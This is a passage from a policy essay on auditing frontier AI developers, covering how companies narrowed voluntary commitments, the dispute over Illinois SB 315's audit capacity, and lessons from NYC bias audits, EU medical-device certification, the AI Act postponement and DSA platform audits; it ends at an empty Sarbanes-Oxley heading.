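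Conversion doesn't explain all of the cuts. Google and TikTok dropped their commitments on political advertising, saying they did not allow such advertising or would soon stop. But even without political advertising, commitments fell from 750 to 539, or 28%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), an earlier count with slightly different totals. The effect of politics is harder to separate, because the platforms filed their new lists in the same month that Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and as a new US administration hostile to European regulation was taking office.

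The EU's code on hate speech also suggests that conversion alone does not make companies leave. The EU brought that code under the same Act, and the European Commission's *First results published under revised Code of Conduct* lists X among the code's twelve signatories. This is only one case, and fact-checking had become far more contentious than removing illegal hate speech.

The platforms may also have stopped promising things they had never done. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a report from a European network of fact-checkers, found that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years, which at least makes their new lists more accurate. One platform also changed what it did. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025) notes that Google announced in June 2025, weeks before the audits could begin, that it would remove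 fact-check summaries from its search results.

Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how much audits improve compliance. If the platforms had been keeping half of their 845 promises, they would have to keep about 73% of the remaining 581 to do as much as before. That seems achievable, but the calculation treats all promises as equally valuable, and the platforms dropped many of the more valuable ones. They have been slow to restore them. LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026) still covers only the commitments on its January 2025 list.

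### Separate legal and voluntary frameworks in AI

AI developers have less freedom than the platforms to drop whole subjects, because SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover. A developer that wants to reduce its legal risk is more likely to write vaguely, or to keep its more ambitious promises in a different document, than to leave a topic out.

Anthropic has published a separate framework for California's law alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The legal framework could be narrower, but confirming that would require checking whether it includes each voluntary promise, such as the roughly yearly outside review and the promise to share risk reports with 200 employees. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, an auditor who checks the legal framework has no reason to test it, and Anthropic could drop it without changing the document that binds it.

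A developer may have good reason to keep two documents. It can try out a demanding new practice in its voluntary policy without risking a fine if the practice turns out badly. If it had only one document, its lawyers might well remove the practice before publication. But customers and journalists may read the voluntary policy and assume that it is legally binding.

It is less clear that the new laws have made AI frameworks vaguer. The frameworks were vague to begin with, and in January 2025 Pistillo noted that Anthropic had not yet defined its highest capability thresholds. Google DeepMind and xAI later loosened their frameworks, while Anthropic made its sentence about consulting outside experts slightly firmer after SB 53 came into force. xAI dropped its thresholds in the month the EU's duties took effect, but a simpler explanation is that its newest model had just exceeded them. These few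 edits went in different directions and don't show a clear trend.

### Ways to discourage narrowing

A legislature can limit how far companies retreat by setting minimum content for their frameworks. Pistillo describes an early draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI that called for developers to define levels of risk, where possible, on a common fixed scale. Under a rule like that, a developer could not replace a number with a vague phrase when its models approached the threshold. But somebody has to set the minimum while the science is still changing, and companies that had promised more might treat it as all that anyone expects of them.

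The Digital Services Act sets a softer minimum. A platform may decline a commitment in the disinformation code, but according to Democracy Reporting International, it must then show that its alternative works at least as well. This leaves room for better ideas, but it depends on a regulator that insists on seeing that evidence. Google, for example, said that it offered users other ways to check facts, but did not name them in the document that listed its commitments.

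Published reasons are easier to require, and California already requires them for material changes to a framework, but LinkedIn's form shows how little they can achieve. When asked on the form to give a reason for each measure it declined, LinkedIn pasted nearly the same paragraph about its risk profile into one entry after another. A stricter rule could require the company to name the sentence it is weakening, say what has changed since it made the promise, and describe what it will do instead. An auditor could then at least check whether the replacement exists. Even LinkedIn's repetitive answers helped show which words the Commission would need to define before an auditor could apply them consistently.

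Legislators could also reduce the risk companies take when they promise more than the law requires. A law might make the minimum fully enforceable but require a company that missed a promise beyond it only to disclose and correct the failure, with a fine only for hiding it. A company that made the 14-day promise would then have to report its late answers but would not be punished for them. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction, because its auditors will report whether a developer has "substantially" complied. That should ease the fear that every trivial lapse counts as a failure, although auditors may disagree about what is substantial.

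Such protection could lead companies to move as much as they can into the protected category. A developer could win praise for a long list of ambitious promises, miss most of them and report each failure on time. The protection would therefore have to lapse after repeated failures, and the minimum would have to be strong enough that the public could rely on it alone. Wildeford similarly argues that the threat behind voluntary commitments in general works only while governments and the public are paying attention.

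## The argument for building audit capacity before requiring audits

Companies may narrow their promises when audits approach, as the platforms did under the EU's disinformation code, so an audit requirement has to achieve enough to be worth that loss. Opponents of Illinois' SB 315 argued in 2026 that it could not, because nobody was ready to carry out the audits. Their argument has four steps:

1. A useful audit needs agreed criteria, competent and independent auditors, access to the evidence, and a regulator able to supervise the auditors and act on their findings. Together these make up audit capacity.
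2. Frontier AI does not yet have this capacity.
3. An audit without it costs money and may mislead the people who rely on it.
4. Legislators should therefore build the capacity first and require audits later.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the bill's opponents did little to defend, which is that capacity will grow while legislators wait.

### The dispute over SB 315

At a committee hearing on 13 May 2026, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators amended the bill the following week, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others had asked for changes. The amendments clarified who could audit and what an audit should cover, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which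 gave companies another year to prepare. Concern about unready auditors had therefore helped change the bill before the final vote. Curran became a co-sponsor, and the bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

This did not satisfy the trade groups. TechNet told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, told the bill's sponsor in a letter that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. On the morning of the House vote, Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked legislators to oppose the bill. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, is quoted in WIRED's *Illinois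 Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* complaining that companies would have to "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors".

After the vote, two groups asked Governor Pritzker for a veto. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, wrote for the trade association NetChoice that developers would face an impossible choice. They could try to hire auditors who did not exist to apply standards that did not exist, or they could risk a penalty of up to $3 million. The Computer & Communications Industry Association was more measured. In CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), it called the audit duty "premature" and asked Illinois to settle four questions first:

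- whether qualified and credible auditors exist
- what standards they would apply
- how the state would keep their work consistent and hold them accountable
- whether the state needs to license or certify them

CCIA held up Virginia as a model, because its legislature had ordered a study of such questions before imposing any duty.

Ten days after Pritzker signed the bill, the NYU Stern Center replied that developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, that the audit checks a developer only against its own framework, and that the law would draw people into auditing. If the audit is that limited, it needs less capacity than the trade groups assumed, and much of that capacity could exist by 2028 if demand attracts auditors.

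Many parties to this dispute have money at stake. Google is a partner of Chamber of Progress and would have to pay for audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, and both prefer similar rules across the states. Several auditors who have since called for stricter rules sell the services those rules would require.

### How much capacity a modest audit needs

The NYU Stern Center's point about criteria applies to much of the audit, but not all of it. Cooley, a law firm, describes the audit as a check of whether the developer has substantially complied with the whole Act, which contains duties beyond the framework. An auditor can easily check some of these from dates and documents, such as the duties to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and to publish a report before deploying a new model.

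Other parts of the Act are harder to apply. In testimony on 26 May, Bos asked what "meaningful" human oversight of an AI system would involve, and whether a person would have to review every decision or every tenth one. Bos concluded that auditors could not assess such terms and that the audit would become "theater". This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but "meaningful" oversight appears in the definition of catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore seldom have to decide whether a real system had enough oversight, and would more often check whether the developer had assessed that kind of risk at all. Where some clauses are vague, an auditor could still test the clear ones and list the rest as untestable.

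Auditors' lack of access to evidence is a poor reason to delay requiring audits, because waiting does little to give them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in December 2025 that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with more had negotiated contracts with the developer, usually in confidence. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Illinois Act instead gives the auditor access to all necessary materials and requires the auditor to follow the developer's security protocols. Those protocols partly address Kovacevich's worry about exposing sensitive systems, although an inexperienced auditor could still leak something by mistake.

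The trade groups have a better case on supervision. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act creates no licence, registry or board that could admit auditors or discipline them. They founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from a recognised profession. The attorney general can act against a developer that skips its audit, but no public body is responsible for detecting a careless audit. The White House accord has a similar gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm also sells AI audits, calls it a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors.

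*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of auditors who do poor work. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to check whether they reach the same conclusion. Such a body needs its own specialists. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), who compared nine audit regimes in other industries, therefore ask both who should do the audits and how much capacity public bodies need. A state could start compliance audits without this body, but the results would deserve less trust.

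### The auditors available now

Bos's claim that the auditors do not exist is too strong, because several kinds of organisation could do at least part of the auditing. Illinois, for example, accepts an auditor with experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | What it does well | Main weakness |
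|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC | Checking an organisation against stated controls | Little experience with frontier models |
| Technology auditors | A-LIGN, Schellman | Auditing security and management systems | Tests for dangerous capabilities are outside their usual work |
| Specialist evaluators | METR, Transluce, Apollo Research | Testing frontier models | Little experience of compliance audits; dependence on developers for access |
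| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models before release | Difficulty hiring and keeping enough specialists |

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported SB 315, told WIRED that people broadly expect developers to be able to use the accounting firms. He thought developers might also use members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations. Malackowski and Malackowski believe that accounting firms will be able to hire technical staff but will struggle more to fit that staff's work into a method that meets auditing standards.

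Many of the specialists have research relationships with the developers they would examine. According to Crowell & Moring, the statute's ban covers financial interests, so Malackowski and Malackowski seem to go too far when they write that it forbids these relationships. An evaluator that had worked with a developer for free would probably remain eligible, while the eligibility of one that had recently sold it testing services would be less certain. Evaluators who take no money may still hesitate to criticise a developer whose goodwill they need for access to its next model.

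Developers pay the accounting firms and technology auditors directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that specialist evaluators sometimes depend on developers for funding as well as access. Government institutes avoid this conflict of interest because taxpayers fund them. But a developer cannot simply hire one each year, and the institutes' priorities can change with the government.

The signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and Stan's list of deadlines names no firms. Their choice of auditors will give some indication of what they expect from an audit. An accounting firm working alone could check whether a control operated, but would struggle to judge the quality of a jailbreak test (an attempt to get past a model's safeguards).

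### Existing standards and the UK roadmap

The trade groups are right that no accepted standard covers the safety of frontier models, but auditors could build on existing standards for AI management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks, how the organisation assesses them and how it reviews its own performance. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

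These standards suit the procedural half of a compliance audit, in which an auditor judges whether a developer has a working process for approving a release and keeps adequate records. But ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer, and lets each one decide how much risk is acceptable. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a test for biological weapons risk was demanding enough.

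Researchers have started to build audit capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for what an assessment should disclose about the evaluator's identity, the scope, and any limits on access or publication. Readers can use it to see how much freedom an evaluator had, but it does not define what counts as passing. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that companies should not judge their own safety, whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one.

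The British government has taken an approach closer to what CCIA wanted. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it planned to start by bringing together experts to draft a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, with professional certification to come later. It also set aside £11 million for research into new ways of testing AI systems. The roadmap covers AI assurance in general, including audits of tools that screen job applicants, so only part of this work will help with frontier models. It also doesn't require anyone to buy an audit, so it is unclear who will employ the new auditors.

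### A rough estimate of the shortage

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for regular public counts of audit capacity. Without such a count, any estimate has to use assumed figures, but even a crude one helps to show what matters. The number of specialists needed is:

> developers covered × expert-weeks per audit ÷ weeks a specialist spends on audits each year

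Suppose the law covers ten developers and 25 suitable specialists are available, excluding anyone who works for a developer or has financial ties to one. Suppose also that each specialist spends 40 weeks a year on audits and that an expert-week costs $8,000. A light audit costing $400,000, which is within the paper's range for the lowest of its four levels, would then take 50 expert-weeks. A deeper audit costing $2 million would take 250. The $2 million is also an assumption, because the paper gives only a minimum of about $1 million for its second level.

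| Type of audit | Expert-weeks from specialists, per developer | Total for ten developers | Specialists needed | Specialists available (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 | 500 | 13 | 25 |
| Deeper, done entirely by specialists | 250 | 2,500 | 63 | 25 |
| Deeper, with accountants doing 60% of the work | 100 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |

On these figures, light audits are possible now, but deeper ones are possible only if accountants and security auditors do most of the routine work. This result is sensitive to the number of available specialists, and ten would be too few even for light audits.

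But deeper audits done entirely by specialists would need only 38 people beyond the 25 assumed to be available. That is a plausible number to train or recruit in the eighteen months between the signing and the start of the duty. Filling the gap would be much harder if the law covered hundreds of companies. The calculation also doesn't account for differences in expertise, since an expert in biological weapons cannot replace one in computer security, or for timing. The duty starts on the same day for every existing large developer, so they may all want auditors at once.

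Paying for audits should be less of an obstacle than finding specialists to do them. The audit requirement applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, although Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for startups. A $2 million audit would cost a covered developer less than 0.4% of its revenue. Developers this large can also offer the specialists jobs, probably at higher pay than an audit firm or nonprofit can afford.

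With so few developers, the limits that other fields place on fees from a single client would leave little room for competition. Under a 15% limit, an auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them all the same would need at least seven clients. If there were ten developers, only one such firm could exist, and under a 10% limit it would need all ten as clients. Firms with plenty of other business, such as the large accounting firms, could easily meet either limit, so a strict rule would favour the auditors who know least about frontier models. Specialists could still work as subcontractors, but the rule would have little effect unless the same limit applied to them.

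### Watermarking, where the duty came before the standard

Rules on watermarking AI-generated material give some evidence of what happens when a law precedes its standards. Watermarking hides a signal in the material so that software can recognise it later. A California law requires the disclosure in such material to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible, and the EU's AI Act requires robust marks in similar terms. Neither law specifies how much editing a mark must survive.

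*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) tested one watermarking system each for text, audio, images and video. Detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 original text and audio samples, but in only 1 of 20 after ordinary changes such as paraphrasing or a different playback speed. The marks in images and video survived in 19 of 20 edited samples. The test used only five originals for each system, but the difference is large. Because no threshold separates fragile marks from sturdy ones, a company could use either and claim to follow the law. This supports the trade groups' fear of what CCIA called "process for process's sake".

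Nemecek and colleagues treat standards, audits and enforcement as functions that develop together, so they do not ask legislators to wait until everything is ready. Their one strict requirement on order is that a benchmark must exist before a rule can refer to it. By that reasoning, a legislature can require auditors to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but should not yet require them to certify that a model's risk is below a certain limit, because nobody has agreed on what that limit should be.

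Delay also does not necessarily produce the missing standard. California delayed the start of its law to match the EU's, and both jurisdictions are now waiting for the same benchmark. The EU's code of practice does not specify a marking technique because no single technique has all the properties the Act requires.

### Which comes first, auditors or demand

One problem with building audit capacity first is that accounting firms and legislators can each reasonably wait for the other to act. A firm that trains thirty people to audit frontier developers will lose money if no law or customer demands the audits, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are so few auditors.

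The record so far suggests that waiting will not solve this quickly. The leading developers promised outside testing in July 2023. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that auditing in its full sense still did not exist. Besides METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, it cited a few encouraging exceptions: outsiders had reviewed the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's systems. The tests between the two companies were useful, but the testers were competitors, not independent auditors.

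A legal duty with a future start date is one way to build audit capacity, because audit firms can invest now for customers they know they will have in 2028. The NYU Stern Center makes this argument when it says the law will be a catalyst. The argument is persuasive about the number of auditors but less so about their quality, since developers choose whom to hire and guaranteed demand attracts careless auditors as well as careful ones. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor asks for rules under the White House accord partly to stop firms that do poor work from undercutting those that do it properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise warns that demanding the impossible encourages auditors to cut corners.

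Legislators and companies have several other ways to build capacity, and most could begin before a duty applies.

A trial audit with no penalty for a bad result can show a developer which of its promises an auditor cannot test. The accord's audits could serve this purpose for the whole industry if the companies published the methods their auditors used.

Governments can pay to train auditors and to research better tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers, including graduate students, because many already have the technical skills and could use the income. However, some will later want jobs at AI developers, so the programme would need rules about moving between auditing and working for a developer.

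Large customers and insurers can create demand for paid voluntary audits without a general law. A government could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the military unless an accredited auditor had examined the developer, and insurers could charge less to businesses that use audited models. These measures would not reach developers that sell little to governments or large businesses.

A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper. Virginia's SB 384, the law that CCIA praised, ordered officials to study whether a licensing scheme was feasible. Licensing directly addresses Curran's example of the next-door neighbour, and a regulator could withdraw the licence of a firm that did careless work. But it would shrink an already small pool of auditors, and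 a regulator that writes the entry requirements too early might exclude the specialists who know the models best. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several tiers of accreditation and would still let unaccredited experts do limited technical work under supervision.

An auditor that criticises a developer in good faith could face a lawsuit from a company many times its size. Some auditors might therefore refuse the riskiest clients, which most need outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting auditors that follow established good practice, with limits so that an injured person can still sue someone.

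None of these measures requires Illinois to suspend its audit duty, and some would work better with a fixed deadline. As of December 2026, the state has almost thirteen months before the duty begins. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. This would cost little and partly address Bos's complaint that the law sets out no path or timetable for developing audit standards.

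Bos's proposal has a similar gap. NetChoice wanted the duty to begin only after a study had been done and somebody had developed the "necessary foundational elements", but it did not say who should develop them or by when. Companies that would rather avoid audits would have little reason to help finish the work. A legislature that wants to build capacity first could reduce this risk by naming the body that must write the criteria, setting it a deadline, and deciding in advance what auditors should use if the body misses it.

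## Cases where audits were required before they could be done well

People who want to build audit capacity first are predicting that an audit duty imposed before auditors and criteria are ready will produce poor audits, and that a later start would produce better ones. Evidence from other fields can test both predictions. In four of the five cases below, the early results were poor or needlessly expensive, and in the fifth the EU postponed the duty days before it began. It is less clear that a later start would have helped, because some of these laws had faults that more time would not have fixed. The five cases are also not a fair sample, because evaluators seldom write long reports on schemes that worked from the start.

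### New York City's bias audits of hiring software

According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

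The audit is fairly simple. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each racial group and gender by dividing the rate at which the tool selects that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

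The city finished its detailed rules in April 2023, three months before enforcement began. The rules specified what an audit should report and which data it should use. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they left the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because each employer decides whether its own software falls under the law. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing has decided its software is exempt, uses no such software, or is breaking the law.

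The city's enforcement agency could not tell them apart either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but this was weak evidence of compliance, because only three of the 12 test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line reached the right place. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations by employers that had not disclosed their use of AI.

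DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department responsible accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more checks on its own initiative. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees, which might have been more useful before the audit duty began.

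A later start would have helped a little, because auditors would have had longer with the final rules. It would not have changed who decides whether the law applies, or made the department look for employers that kept quiet. The law failed mainly because it was poorly designed and weakly enforced, so a start in 2026 would probably have gone much the same way. Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems, since a developer's revenue and computing power determine whether it must be audited. There are also few enough large developers for the attorney general to list them all.

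### Certifying medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is much better evidence for building capacity first. Before a manufacturer can sell a medium- or high-risk device, such as a hip replacement, it must be assessed and certified by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017, after several safety scandals under its older, looser rules. It was meant to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest.

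Manufacturers of existing devices therefore needed new certificates, and the notified bodies that issue them needed new approval first. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' association, shows that only 18 had approval in 2020 and 25 in 2021. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that approval took 1,041 days on average, while the original lead time was three years, or about 1,096 days. A typical notified body that applied on the day the regulation came into force would have gained approval less than two months before the planned start. A certificate covering both a device and its manufacturer's quality system usually takes another 13 to 24 months.

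The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) tracks the queue. It uses figures the European Commission collected up to October 2022 and the institute's own surveys since April 2023. The table gives running totals.

| Date | Applications | Certificates issued | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, when the rules began to apply | 2,721 | 340 | 12 |
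| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 34 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 43 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because one application can lead to several certificates and the totals include applications that failed.

By the end of 2022 the EU was close to a serious shortage of medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) counted 21,376 old certificates that would expire by May 2024, most of them in the last five months. At the rate they were working, notified bodies would have issued about 7,000 new ones by then. Once an old certificate expired, the manufacturer could no longer put the device on the market, however safe it was. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December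 2028 for the others. It has also twice extended the deadlines in a related regulation on diagnostic tests.

The notified bodies were only partly responsible for the queue. Team-NB (2023) complained that many manufacturers applied late and sent incomplete files, and that officials published guidance late, so staff constantly needed retraining. Team-NB is an association of notified bodies and has an interest in saying this, but the law that granted the extension, as reproduced by EU Monitor, also cites unprepared manufacturers, especially smaller ones, alongside too little capacity. Many manufacturers also seem to have waited for a deadline. To qualify for the extension, they had to apply by May 2024, and the number of applications rose by 5,563 in the four months to June 2024, the largest increase in the series.

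Notified bodies lack enough of particular skills, a shortage that their total number does not show. In the Commission's survey, 631 of 1,149 refusals happened because the notified body lacked approval for that kind of device. Few bodies can assess complex products such as active implants. A count of AI auditors could also fail to show a shortage of particular skills.

By February 2026 there were 52 notified bodies approved for medical devices, and the Commission reports that manufacturers and others no longer see their number as a main problem. But notified bodies still interpret the rules differently, and manufacturers cannot predict how long certification will take. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY in which more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges. The European Commission's *Proposal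 for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the rules, acknowledges that repeated extensions gave more time but "could not solve the underlying structural problems".

Timing was therefore a large part of the cause, though not all of it. The EU began the transition period for manufacturers and notified bodies on the same day, although manufacturers could do little until notified bodies had approval. A later start for manufacturers would have prevented much of the queue, but it would not have fixed requirements that are out of proportion to the risk of a simple device, or stopped national authorities from applying the same text differently. The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation* (2025) finds that the regulation strengthened safety requirements and oversight, but at disproportionate cost. The full evaluation records no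 major safety crisis since the new rules were introduced.

The EU later tried to have enough auditors in place before obligations took effect. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, member states must "strive to ensure" that there are enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before most of the manufacturers' duties begin. Springlex's *Article 35 Notification* (2024) reproduces the clause. The clause only requires member states to try, but it does give them a date for building capacity.

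The comparison with Illinois is less worrying because the state does not require official approval of auditors, so no approval queue can delay the first audits in 2028. Some critics of the law want the state to license auditors. Licensing would provide a check on quality but would also create a queue, so the state would need to open the scheme well before the audit duty began.

### The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules

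The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they took effect, whereas with medical devices it discovered the shortage only after the duty had started. The AI rules cover systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. For most of these systems the provider checks its own compliance, so the main problem is a lack of criteria rather than a lack of auditors.

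The criteria were to come from technical standards covering, for example, how to measure accuracy and document the result. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing the standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the duties partly so that companies would have the standards and guidelines first.

The EU's amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

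The delay was hardest on companies that had prepared for the original date. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* warned that many organisations would have to revisit their compliance plans, which implies that they had already made plans. Suppose a bank had hired staff and documented its credit-scoring system by June 2026, while a rival had done nothing. The bank would have spent its money at least sixteen months earlier than necessary, and it may have to redo part of the work because it did it without the standards. The rival would have lost nothing by waiting. It is unclear how many companies were in the bank's position.

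Those companies will probably be more skeptical of the December 2027 deadline. Managers deciding when to start preparing now have to estimate whether the date will hold, and the experience of device manufacturers suggests it may not. Waiting also makes another delay more likely, since legislators find it hard to enforce a deadline that most companies are about to miss. But the damage is limited because the EU left much of the Act unchanged. The National Law Review calls it a mistake to read the amendment as a broad pause, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule the following week.

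Timing explains this case better than it explains any of the others. The EU set a start date for the duty that depended on other people finishing the standards, and they did not finish. It could have let the duty begin in August and delayed the fines for a year, as it did with general-purpose models, which would have rewarded the companies that had prepared. But only a small group of companies provides the most capable general-purpose models, and they had a code of practice to follow. The high-risk rules cover a far larger and more varied group, and without standards each provider would have had to invent its own method.

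The postponement will have been worthwhile only if the standards bodies finish the standards. They have already missed one deadline, and the EU has given them more time.

### How auditors of large platforms dealt with missing criteria

The EU required yearly audits of the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act without waiting for criteria to audit them against. The audits first covered the duties in the law itself, and later the disinformation code as well. Platforms and search engines hire the auditors and must publish the reports. Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024.

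Many of the Act's terms need interpretation. LinkedIn, for example, had to turn "without undue delay" into a time limit, and the Act also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal material. The European Commission's rules for conducting the audits arrived about halfway through the first audit period and left each auditor to set its own criteria. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* adds that most of the audit firms had experience mainly in financial and sustainability reporting.

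Most of the auditors responded by leaving the interpretation to their clients. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how EY, which audited Facebook, copied the text of each legal duty into the space for criteria and added Facebook's own definitions of terms where it had them. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, said that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated in its report that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's responsibility. EY therefore measured Facebook against Facebook's reading of the law. Facebook interpreted "without undue delay" in one article as 72 hours, and it counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal material after seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block.

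Auditors reduced their exposure in other ways too:

- They skipped duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. EY explained that the investigations might produce contrary evidence.
- They checked how a platform had assessed its risks, but apparently not whether it had found the right ones.
- They gave no opinion on the design or operation of algorithms. EY's stated reason was that algorithms may not work as intended, which is surely a reason to examine them.
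- They described their own tests of the platforms only briefly. A typical test was to inspect one submitted complaint and confirm that the sender received an automatic reply.

These habits affected EY's audit of Facebook and Instagram. Large platforms must offer users a feed not based on profiling. Campaign groups had pointed out that on these two platforms, a user's choice of that feed did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem. It had never said what a real choice would require, so it had no standard for failing the company.

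Auditors have understandable reasons for this caution. A firm that declares a platform compliant could look foolish, or face a legal claim, if the Commission later fines the platform for the same conduct. Auditors also do not write the law. Holznagel replies that auditors cannot assess compliance with a law without interpreting it, and that some disagreement between them would be healthy. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, puts more weight on the missing standards, comparing the first round of audits to financial audits without agreed definitions, where the outcome depends on the auditor.

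FTI Consulting's audit of X, done under the same law in the same round, suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle. FTI examined X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them, and reported seeing no evidence that X had carried them out in a robust and effective way. To judge whether X's terms were clear, it ran readability tests and stated the benchmark. It found many more failures than the other auditors did, though X may have complied less. FTI is only one example, but it shows that an auditor could have set usable criteria in 2024 if it had been willing to.

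Most of the changes Holznagel wants would need no new law. Auditors could stop skipping duties that are under investigation, state what each duty requires and test the platforms properly. The first reports did at least make the platforms' private definitions public. A regulator that thinks 72 hours is too long can now say so, which would give the next auditor a firmer standard. Such corrections could begin only after a first audit, so delaying audits until the criteria improved might have meant waiting for something that only audits would produce. The risk is that nobody makes the corrections and the first round's habits become normal.

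### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

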